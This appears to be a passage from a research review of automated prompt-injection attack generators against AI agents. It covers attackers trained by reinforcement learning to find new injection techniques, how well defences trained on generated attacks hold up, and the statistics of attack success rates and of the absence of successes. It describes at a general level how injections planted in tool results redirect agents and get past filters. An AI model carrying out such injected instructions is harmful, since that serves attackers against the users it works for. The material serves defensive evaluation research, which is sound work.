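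They also compared AutoDojo with four earlier generators, including AgentVigil and PISmith, at an equal number of agent runs. With no defence, the best of the four reached 23.1% on GPT-4o-mini, whereas AgentDojo's single hand-written template reached 58.6%. Against PIGuard, the best earlier generator reached 18.1% and the template 0%. So at this budget, the earlier generators beat the template only where the defence recognised it. The four methods normally use a larger budget. With their usual training schedules, RL-Hammer and PISmith improved against nearly every defence, PISmith by a lot, but AutoDojo was still the strongest attack against eight of the defences.

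AutoDojo scores below the template in several rows of the table because Ma and colleagues don't let it return a starting injection unchanged, since they wanted to measure what new text adds. A real attacker would use whichever attack works better, so the higher of the two scores is the safer estimate of the risk for each defence.

They give no confidence intervals and say they draw conclusions only from large gaps. Their conclusion about PIGuard does rest on a large gap, but they also write that AutoDojo more than doubled the static rate against DRIFT on every model. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from one pair to about six.

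### When the generated attacks are published

Ma and colleagues released AutoDojo's code and a library of the injections it produced for each model and defence. The library is a fixed set, so a developer can train a filter on it. A high score on the library would then be no better evidence of how the filter handles new attacks than PIGuard's 0% was.

A tester can, however, run the code again on the retrained filter. Ma and colleagues argue that attackers can therefore always respond to the latest filter, and that defenders can't win by filtering. They base this on the general logic of adaptive attacks, not on an experiment in which they retrained a filter and attacked it again. PromptFuzz provides some evidence from a related case, since a new search still worked on a GPT-3.5 that had learned to resist the old seeds.

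Rerunning the program doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the generator always uses the same three sources of starting injections, five styles and one rewriting model. A developer who trained on the output of many runs could overfit a defence to AutoDojo's way of writing, and later runs would then overstate the defence's strength. Adding new attacks from the literature as starting points or styles would help, and AutoDojo's design makes that easy.

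Fresh attacks also make scores harder to compare. AutoDojo's rate against PIGuard was 28.0% with its original rewriting model, but 26.2% and 24.9% with two others. If two developers run the program a year apart with different models, part of the difference between their results will come from the rewriting model. A frozen library avoids this, so a tester who wants both comparable and realistic scores needs to run the frozen library as well as fresh attacks.

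### Training on what an attacker finds

*PIPETTE*, by the same four researchers (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the most successful attacker supplies the best examples for training a model on generated attacks. It ran two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, for 250 training steps each on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn and kept every payload that worked along the way.

Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the pairs at least once and produced 7,132 working payloads. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the two were much closer, at 27.32% and 25.18%.

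He and colleagues then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to repeat the actions it took when no injection was present. In reinforcement learning, it chooses its own actions and is rewarded for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo pairs with three attacks: a fixed template that imitates chat formatting, TAP, and the evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues had used. The searches had about 250 attempts per pair. The table shows how many of the 40 pairs the most successful of the three attacks worked on. The last column is for PIPETTE's own attacker.

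| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

In three of the four set-ups, the attacker that had broken more training pairs produced the less robust model. But only the first row has a large gap, 19 against 11, and the others differ by one or two pairs. Even the large gap is weak evidence, because a gap that size would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two results came from separate samples. PISmith's far larger collection for Qwen3-4B brought no clear benefit, which is evidence against the assumption that more successes make better training data, but the table doesn't establish that they make worse data.

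The 40 pairs also cover only 17 attacker goals. He and colleagues chose pairs on which a static attack had already broken the undefended Qwen3-4B, so these are known weak spots rather than unusually hard cases. They sorted the candidates by attacker goal and took the first ten from each suite. As a result, all ten Slack pairs have the same goal, and seven of the ten travel pairs share another. A model that learns to resist the Slack goal could therefore improve on ten pairs at once.

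Some of the low counts come from models that complete fewer tasks of any kind. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before training and only 15% after supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks. A model that fails this often will also often fail to complete the attacker's task.

### A reward for new techniques

He and colleagues think PISmith and RL-Hammer reuse a few techniques on more and more tasks. Both methods have some protection against repetition, but it works on wording, so an attacker can satisfy it by rephrasing the same trick. PIPETTE's attacker earns a reward for techniques instead. It uses a list that it builds from its own successes, rather than one that people wrote in advance, as AutoPI does:

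1. A small language model describes each way in which a successful payload redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers.
2. The program turns the descriptions into embeddings and looks for 32 components from which it can rebuild them, using only a few components for each. Another call to the language model gives every component a name and a definition.
3. When a new payload succeeds, a larger language model rates how completely the known components explain it. The program rescales the rating so that it runs from 0 to 1.
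4. Every 25 training steps, the program rebuilds the list. It adds only descriptions of payloads that scored below 0.5, and it keeps the old ones so that the attacker can't earn the reward again by returning to an earlier trick.

Step 2 is a standard method called sparse dictionary learning. If X holds the embeddings, D the components and Γ the amounts of each component in each description, the program minimises

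½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α Σ|Γ|.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many components, so near-duplicate descriptions end up sharing the same ones.

The reward for a payload is

coverage reward = success × (1 − explained share),

where success is 1 or 0. A working payload that the known components explain at 0.9 earns 0.1, and one they explain at 0.25 earns 0.75. A failed payload earns nothing, so the attacker gains nothing from writing strange text that doesn't work. The coverage reward counts half as much as the ordinary reward for success.

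This attacker broke more training pairs than either rival (70.54% on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama-3.1-8B), although AutoPI's tests had suggested that breadth lowers the success rate. Models trained on this attacker's attacks also did best in all four rows of the table, failing on 15 of 160 pairs in total, compared with 33 for RL-Hammer and 43 for PISmith. This lead was more consistent than the gap between the two older attackers.

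The new reward may be only part of the cause. PIPETTE's attacker worked on 12 task pairs in each training step and the other two attackers on four each, so over 250 steps PIPETTE's made 3,000 draws from the 560 pairs and the others made 1,000 each. Its collection would probably have covered more kinds of task even without the reward. He and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers differ in sampling and in the size of their collections. Running PIPETTE's attacker without the coverage reward, and with everything else unchanged, would separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra sampling.

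PIPETTE checked whether the older attackers had stopped finding new techniques. It listed the components of each attacker's successful attacks at nine points in training and measured how well each list explained the chat-formatting template, which none of the attackers had trained on. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's attacker reached about 0.60. This result supports PIPETTE's explanation, but the score comes from the same grading method that PIPETTE's attacker was trained to satisfy, and nobody has compared the grader's ratings with human judgements.

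The full PIPETTE system also teaches the defending model to check, before each action, whether the last tool result contains an instruction and whether the planned call serves the user's request. He et al. compared it with Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained on template-based injections. Over five static attacks, Meta-SecAlign cut the average attack success rate from 13.5% to 0.8%. The evolutionary search succeeded on five of the 40 pairs against Meta-SecAlign and seven against the undefended model. This smaller reduction is what one would expect if Meta-SecAlign had mostly learned its training templates. The search succeeded on one pair against PIPETTE's model, but that model differs from Meta-SecAlign in its training method as well as its training attacks.

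### An unseen family that got worse

Damianakis and Psounis argue against narrow training by citing a rise in attack success from 25.7% to 30.7%. That rise comes from He et al., the same paper that reported the 21.7% and 41.8% averages. He et al. fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on static attacks plus payloads from RL-Hammer, which clustered on two templates, one of them AgentDojo's message in the user's name. The family that became more effective after the training was attacks in the style of InjecAgent, which broke 21 more of the 420 pairs.

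The same training lowered the average success rate of the unseen static attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%, and that of the evolutionary search on 40 vulnerable pairs from 57.5% to 40.0%. The model therefore became safer overall, but a developer who looked only at the average would have missed that one family of attacks became more effective.

The rise doesn't show that the generated attacks caused the harm, because the 25.7% comes from the model before any of this training, and the training mixed static and generated attacks. Separating their effects would have required a model trained on the static attacks alone.

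They tested an early form of the coverage reward on RL-Hammer in the same paper, which comes closest to a comparison that changes only the reward. They split a run into phases of 50 steps, trained a new defending model on the attacks from each phase, and tested it on the chat-formatting template. The template's success rate rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last without the reward, and fell from 50% to 20% with it. The run with the reward improved much more, but it finished only five points lower, and most of its improvement made up for a bad start that the researchers don't explain.

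Changing what the model learned from the attacks had a larger effect. When He and colleagues also trained the model to check each action against the user's task, the average for unseen static attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.2%, and the figure for the evolutionary search fell from 40.0% to 27.5%. A developer with a narrow set of attacks can apparently reduce overfitting by teaching the model a rule that doesn't depend on how the injection looks.

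Results from these small tests also vary a good deal between set-ups. In PIPETTE, the worst of three attacks, including the evolutionary search, succeeded on 15% of 40 pairs against a Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on RL-Hammer's attacks. In the earlier paper, that search alone succeeded on 40% against a similar model. The training data differed, and the searches may have too, but the same four people produced both figures with the same base model.

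### What model developers report

Google DeepMind continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models, and trains new versions on adversarial data. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) write that such training makes a model more resilient to known attacks but can't show that it is truly robust, because nobody can list all possible attacks. They also found that many defences that did well on their static test set failed after small changes to an attack, which agrees with AutoDojo's results. They recommend protection at every layer of the system around the model.

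Shi and colleagues say that a developer who makes a concerted effort can train a model on attacks without a noticeable loss in its other abilities. In PIPETTE, by contrast, small models got much worse at ordinary tasks under ordinary fine-tuning, and only the full method preserved their performance. Both reports may be right, since a large developer can do far more training and checking.

OpenAI deals with repetition through self-play, in which a trick stops earning GPT-Red rewards once the defenders resist it. PIPETTE's attacker faces a frozen model, on which the same trick would keep working, so it needs a separate reward for novelty. A single pass can't find weaknesses that appear only after the training, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and they leave repeated rounds to later work. Self-play can find such weaknesses because the attacker keeps attacking the defenders as they change.

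Damianakis and Psounis report a problem from Anthropic, where training on tool results left a model more exposed to attacks in pasted text. PIPETTE's reward for new techniques would not have prevented this, because its attacker also plants every payload in tool results. A developer would have to vary where the payloads appear as well as their wording.

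## What a successful or failed search does not show

After training a model on generated attacks, developers usually run another search to check whether the training worked. The search returns an attack success rate (ASR), and both high and low values are easy to misread.

### Free retries and a known task

AutoPI has much better information than most real attackers, including the user's exact request, and it can fail hundreds of times on the same task pair without consequence. Damianakis and Psounis chose these conditions deliberately to test whether any technique still breaks a hardened model, and they write that their figures don't estimate the risk in everyday use.

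Much of AutoPI's score comes from retries. On Qwen3.6-35B, its starting template succeeded on 10.4% of AgentDojo's pairs on the first attempt, and up to 600 rewrites raised the figure to 68.2%. Neither rate measures the real risk. An attacker with an account can test payloads on their own copy of an agent and send only the one that worked, but they don't have the victim's inbox or know the victim's next request. The most relevant measurement would therefore be how often a finished payload works on its first use, on tasks and data not used in the search. That rate can be far below the headline rate, as it was for the universal payloads that failed on GPT-5 in a suite left out of the search.

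Even a first-use rate gives only the chance of success per encounter. If a planted review succeeds in 0.5% of runs and 50,000 shopping agents read it, about 250 of them will follow it. A payload that succeeds 70% of the time does less damage if it sits in an email that only one person's assistant opens.

The main AutoPI tests also attacked models with no defences around them, whereas a commercial agent usually has several. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan emails, files and web pages for injections before the planning model reads them, so an attack tested on the model alone may never reach the model in the product.

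### Goals and places that the tester chose

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test on a hypothetical agent that can send and retrieve email. The testers invent a conversation in which the user mentions private details, such as a passport number, and the attacker tries to get the agent to leak them. The test measures only this kind of theft, so it can't show whether an agent that protects passport numbers would delete messages when a stranger tells it to.

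AutoPI has a similar limit, because the benchmark supplies the attacker's goal and the place for the payload. It also tests only text attacks, not images, and leaves out the gibberish strings that gradient methods produce. AgentDojo always puts the payload where the agent will look, so the ASR overstates the risk by not counting the difficulty of getting it there. But a real attacker can choose the goal and the place to suit the agent's weaknesses, and in that respect the ASR understates the risk. The benchmark can't show which error is larger.

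### Mistakes by the judge

A program decides every AgentDojo result, but most IPI Arena scenarios also rely on a language model, mainly to judge whether the agent hid the harmful action from the user. In AutoPI's test, Qwen3.6-35B was the judge, the target, the writer of the attacks and the simulator of the agent's tools.

A search keeps trying until the judge passes an attempt, so a lenient judge has many chances to err. Suppose the agent takes the harmful action in ten attempts on one scenario but tells the user every time. If the judge wrongly passes 5% of such replies, the search will record a false success about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The harmful action did happen, so this error exaggerates how well attacks stay hidden more than how often they work. It could still change the ranking on IPI Arena, where only two scenarios separate AutoPI's sweep from PIMiner.

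### Attacks that no wording could make succeed

An ASR also depends on how many of the attacker's goals the agent can carry out. To check this ceiling, Damianakis and Psounis count the pairs on which Qwen3.6-35B achieved the goal at least once in 50 runs when the user asked for it directly. If that count were 90% of pairs, an attack with an ASR of 68.2% would have succeeded on about three quarters of the pairs that any attack could break. It would have failed on 31.8% of all pairs, of which 10 percentage points would reflect the agent's inability to carry out the goal and only 21.8 would be evidence of resistance.

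They call this a heuristic bound, and it could be wrong in either direction. The true ceiling could be higher because a model may refuse to send a phishing link when the user asks for one outright, yet send it when a document presents it as a routine step. It could also be lower because an agent under attack has to carry out the attacker's goal in the middle of another task. They describe the check only for Qwen, so Claude Haiku 5.5 may have been unable to do the attacker's task at all in some of the pairs it withstood.

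### Six pairs out of 97

For Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs money to query, Damianakis and Psounis paired each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with one attacker goal chosen at random from the same suite. The table separates the workspace suite from the other three.

| Attacker | Most attempts per pair | Broken in banking, Slack and travel (57 pairs) | Broken in workspace (40 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
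| AgentDojo's strongest template | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| AutoDojo | 30 | 4 | not run |
| PIMiner | 50–200 | 5 | 0 |
| Climbing the Hill | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| AutoPI, sweep without rewriting | 133 | 5 | 0 |
| AutoPI, sweep and rewriting | 529 | 6 | 0 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the template | 601 | 6 | 0 |
| Last two AutoPI runs together | 1,130 | 7 | 0 |

The results support the claim that Haiku 5.5 resists nearly all of these attackers' injections, but they don't support a ranking of the attackers. The AutoPI paper's abstract reports that AutoPI's attack success rate is 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', a difference of one or two pairs here. Four successes in 97 pairs are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 10%, and six with about 2% to 13%.

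Every AutoPI run begins by trying the hand-written template, so the search could hardly do worse than the template. On Haiku, the full sweep then made about 44,500 agent runs to gain two more pairs, and repetition alone might have gained as many. Haiku ran with the default settings of its public interface, so the same payload could fail once and succeed the next time. Qwen3.6-35B always chose the likeliest next word in the AutoPI runs, so repeating a payload would have changed little. Almost all of the rise from 10.4% to 68.2% on Qwen must therefore come from new text, so the Qwen result is much better evidence for search than the Haiku result.

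The sample also underrepresents Workspace, the hardest suite, which makes up 41% of the 97 pairs but 59% of the full benchmark. If Workspace and the other three suites combined are weighted by their shares of the full benchmark, the template's rate falls from 4.1% to about 2.9% and AutoPI's from 6.2% to about 4.3%.

Comparisons of variety are even weaker. Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI's sweep covered five of the six classes of technique on Haiku, against four for Climbing the Hill, two for PIMiner and one for AutoDojo. AutoPI's five classes come from six successes, and one more success could change any of these counts. AutoDojo's four successes all use the same text, which is the attacker's goal with nothing added. This text broke as many pairs as AgentDojo's strongest template, so the template's persuasive wording may have contributed little on this model.

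### What 529 failures rule out

Suppose an attack has the same chance p of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all of n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that n failures leave plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 529 failures, the success rate is probably below about 0.6%. Even at 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

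AutoPI broke none of the 40 workspace task pairs, so by the same arithmetic it could probably break less than about 7% of such pairs.

The limit covers only attempts drawn in the same way. AutoPI's 529 attempts include only four for each sub-technique, so 0.6% is a limit on the average success rate across the sub-techniques. For a single sub-technique, four failures would leave any rate up to 53% plausible even if the three rewrites were independent tries, and they aren't. A method outside the list might work on the first try.

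A search can also test the target fewer times than its budget suggests. On IPI Arena, the model that writes AutoPI's lines refused some of the goals, and 24% of the sweep's attempts produced no usable line. An unbroken scenario therefore received 378 agent runs on average instead of 529. The missing runs are due to the attacking model's refusals, so they are not evidence that the target is strong.

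AutoPI's results on Qwen include a misleading failure. The sweep tried fragmented text, reworded instructions and emotional appeals on hundreds of pairs without success, yet each of these techniques appears in at least one successful attack by PIMiner, Climbing the Hill or AutoDojo. Together, the sweep and the other three methods covered all 34 techniques on the list. The labels show only which techniques a payload contains, so something else in those payloads may have made the attacks succeed. Still, a developer who relied on the sweep alone would not have known that any of the three techniques could appear in a working attack.

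The gap was larger in Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3.8 Flash, where an attacker limited to imitated conversation turns did better than a general one. Damianakis and Psounis interpret the results in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) to mean that the general attacker broke 40% of the scenarios in 150 attempts and the restricted one broke 64%.

The restricted attacker broke at least 24% of the scenarios in the full set that the general attacker had failed to break, or at least two fifths of the general attacker's failures. On each of these scenarios, 150 failed attempts by the general attacker would have put the estimate of its success rate below 2% per attempt. That limit may have been correct for the general attacker, but the restricted one succeeded within the same number of attempts.

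When a fixed set of attacks fails, that shows even less. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon resisted every attack on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark, while 0.7% succeeded against its predecessor, Argon. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google replays a fixed set of attacks from the public contest, so the attacks appear to have been written for older models. Help Net Security doesn't give the number of attacks. If it was 1,000, the rule of three would put the success rate for attacks of that kind below 0.3%, and if it was 100, below 3%. Neither limit would apply to attacks revised for Carbon.

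Vague summaries make results harder to interpret. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the Argon report, calls the model's resistance to injections world class but complains that readers can't work out what many of the scores mean. It quotes the report as saying that Argon resisted attacks "in most test scenarios", which could mean 51% or 99%.

### Estimating the techniques not yet found

The rule of three applies to a search that finds nothing. For a search that finds some successes, software testers have borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as the same problem, with test inputs as the animals and program behaviours as the species.

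The usual estimate of the chance that the next specimen belongs to a new species, called Good-Turing, is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of specimens. For prompt injection, the specimens could be successful payloads and the species their techniques. If 6 of 200 successful payloads are each the only example of their technique, the chance that the next success uses a new technique is about 6/200, or 3%. This is because a payload picked at random from the 200 uses a technique absent from the other 199 only if it is one of the six.

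Counting the techniques seen once or twice also helps to estimate how many remain undiscovered. A common formula, from the statistician Anne Chao, is f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ is the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. With six seen once and three seen twice, the estimate is six undiscovered techniques. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) shows how to project the discovery probability from such counts. In this example, the probability would fall from 3% to about 1% after another 200 successes.

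The method can also set an upper limit on the probability of success when no attack has succeeded. A first success would be something new, so it can't be more probable than seeing anything new at all. For an agent, the species could be sequences of tool calls, which VeriGrey already records. If 500 failed attempts produced ten sequences that occurred only once, the limit would be about 2%. With only one such sequence, the limit would be 0.2%, which is lower than the 0.6% given by the rule of three.

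These estimates assume that the next attempt comes from the same process as the earlier ones, but an adaptive search deliberately changes its process. *STADS* notes that in search-based testing, the species that future inputs discover depend on the "fitness" of past ones. A program that keeps rewriting its successes will produce the same few techniques repeatedly. Hardly any technique will appear exactly once, so the estimate will fall towards zero whether or not other techniques would work. For example, AutoPI's rewriting strategy stopped finding new techniques early, although the sweep went on to find more on the same target.

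A sweep deliberately moves on to other techniques, so a technique may appear once only because the program seldom tried it. Stopping at the first success on each pair distorts the counts further. A single wrong label can also make a technique that was never used appear once. In a check of AutoPI's labelling, about 11% of the sub-techniques reported by a single call to the labelling model were wrong, though the final labels didn't rest on a single call.

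Damianakis and Psounis come close to this kind of estimate in their comparison at equal numbers of successes, which averages the technique count over up to 5,000 random subsets. This method, which ecologists call rarefaction, corrects for unequal sample sizes but doesn't estimate how many techniques remain unseen. Their labels are enough to count the techniques seen only once, but the objections about adaptive search would still apply.

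A tester could get around those objections by treating each whole search as a single sample. They could run the search ten times from scratch and count the techniques that appear in only one of the ten. This would take a lot of compute, because AutoPI's sweep of AgentDojo against Qwen took 305,400 agent runs, and ten sweeps would take about three million. The estimate would also apply only to another run of the same search, not to what a different attacker might find.

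### Defences that rewording cannot test

Some defences work however an injection is worded. CaMeL's plan comes only from the user's request, so no rewording can add a step to it. Damianakis and Psounis point out that rewriting the injection can't test such a design. AutoDojo's zero success rate against CaMeL on GPT-4o-mini follows from how CaMeL works, and a longer search for better wording would add little information.

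Commercial systems often combine fixed rules with checks made by models. Google has fixed rules outside the model that restrict which links and outside addresses Gemini can open or send data to, "because no detector catches every injection attempt". An injection that fools the model still fails if it needs a forbidden address. Gemini also uses a language model to vet commands and another agent to evaluate proposed actions. Wording might influence both, so a rewording search is a reasonable test of them.

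Damianakis and Psounis replayed AutoPI's successful injections for 351 pairs against defences that limit an agent's actions. The injections succeeded again for 7.7% of pairs with Progent (about 27), 2.6% with DRIFT (about 9) and 8.3% with ROPE (about 29).

These rates are lower bounds on what AutoPI could achieve, because the search never saw the defences and could not revise an attack that a defence blocked. Each pair also got only one payload and one run. The replay left out the pairs that AutoPI had failed to break without a defence, and it didn't cover the workspace suite. The defences also made the agent worse at ordinary tasks, so the rates may be low partly because the agent did less of everything.

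A proper test would look for harmful actions that the rules allow. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the policy has to permit a payment, and the test would check whether a false invoice can change the amount or the payee without breaking a rule. To find such cases, a program would have to vary the user's request, the attacker's goal and the place where the false information appears. AutoPI takes all three from the benchmark.
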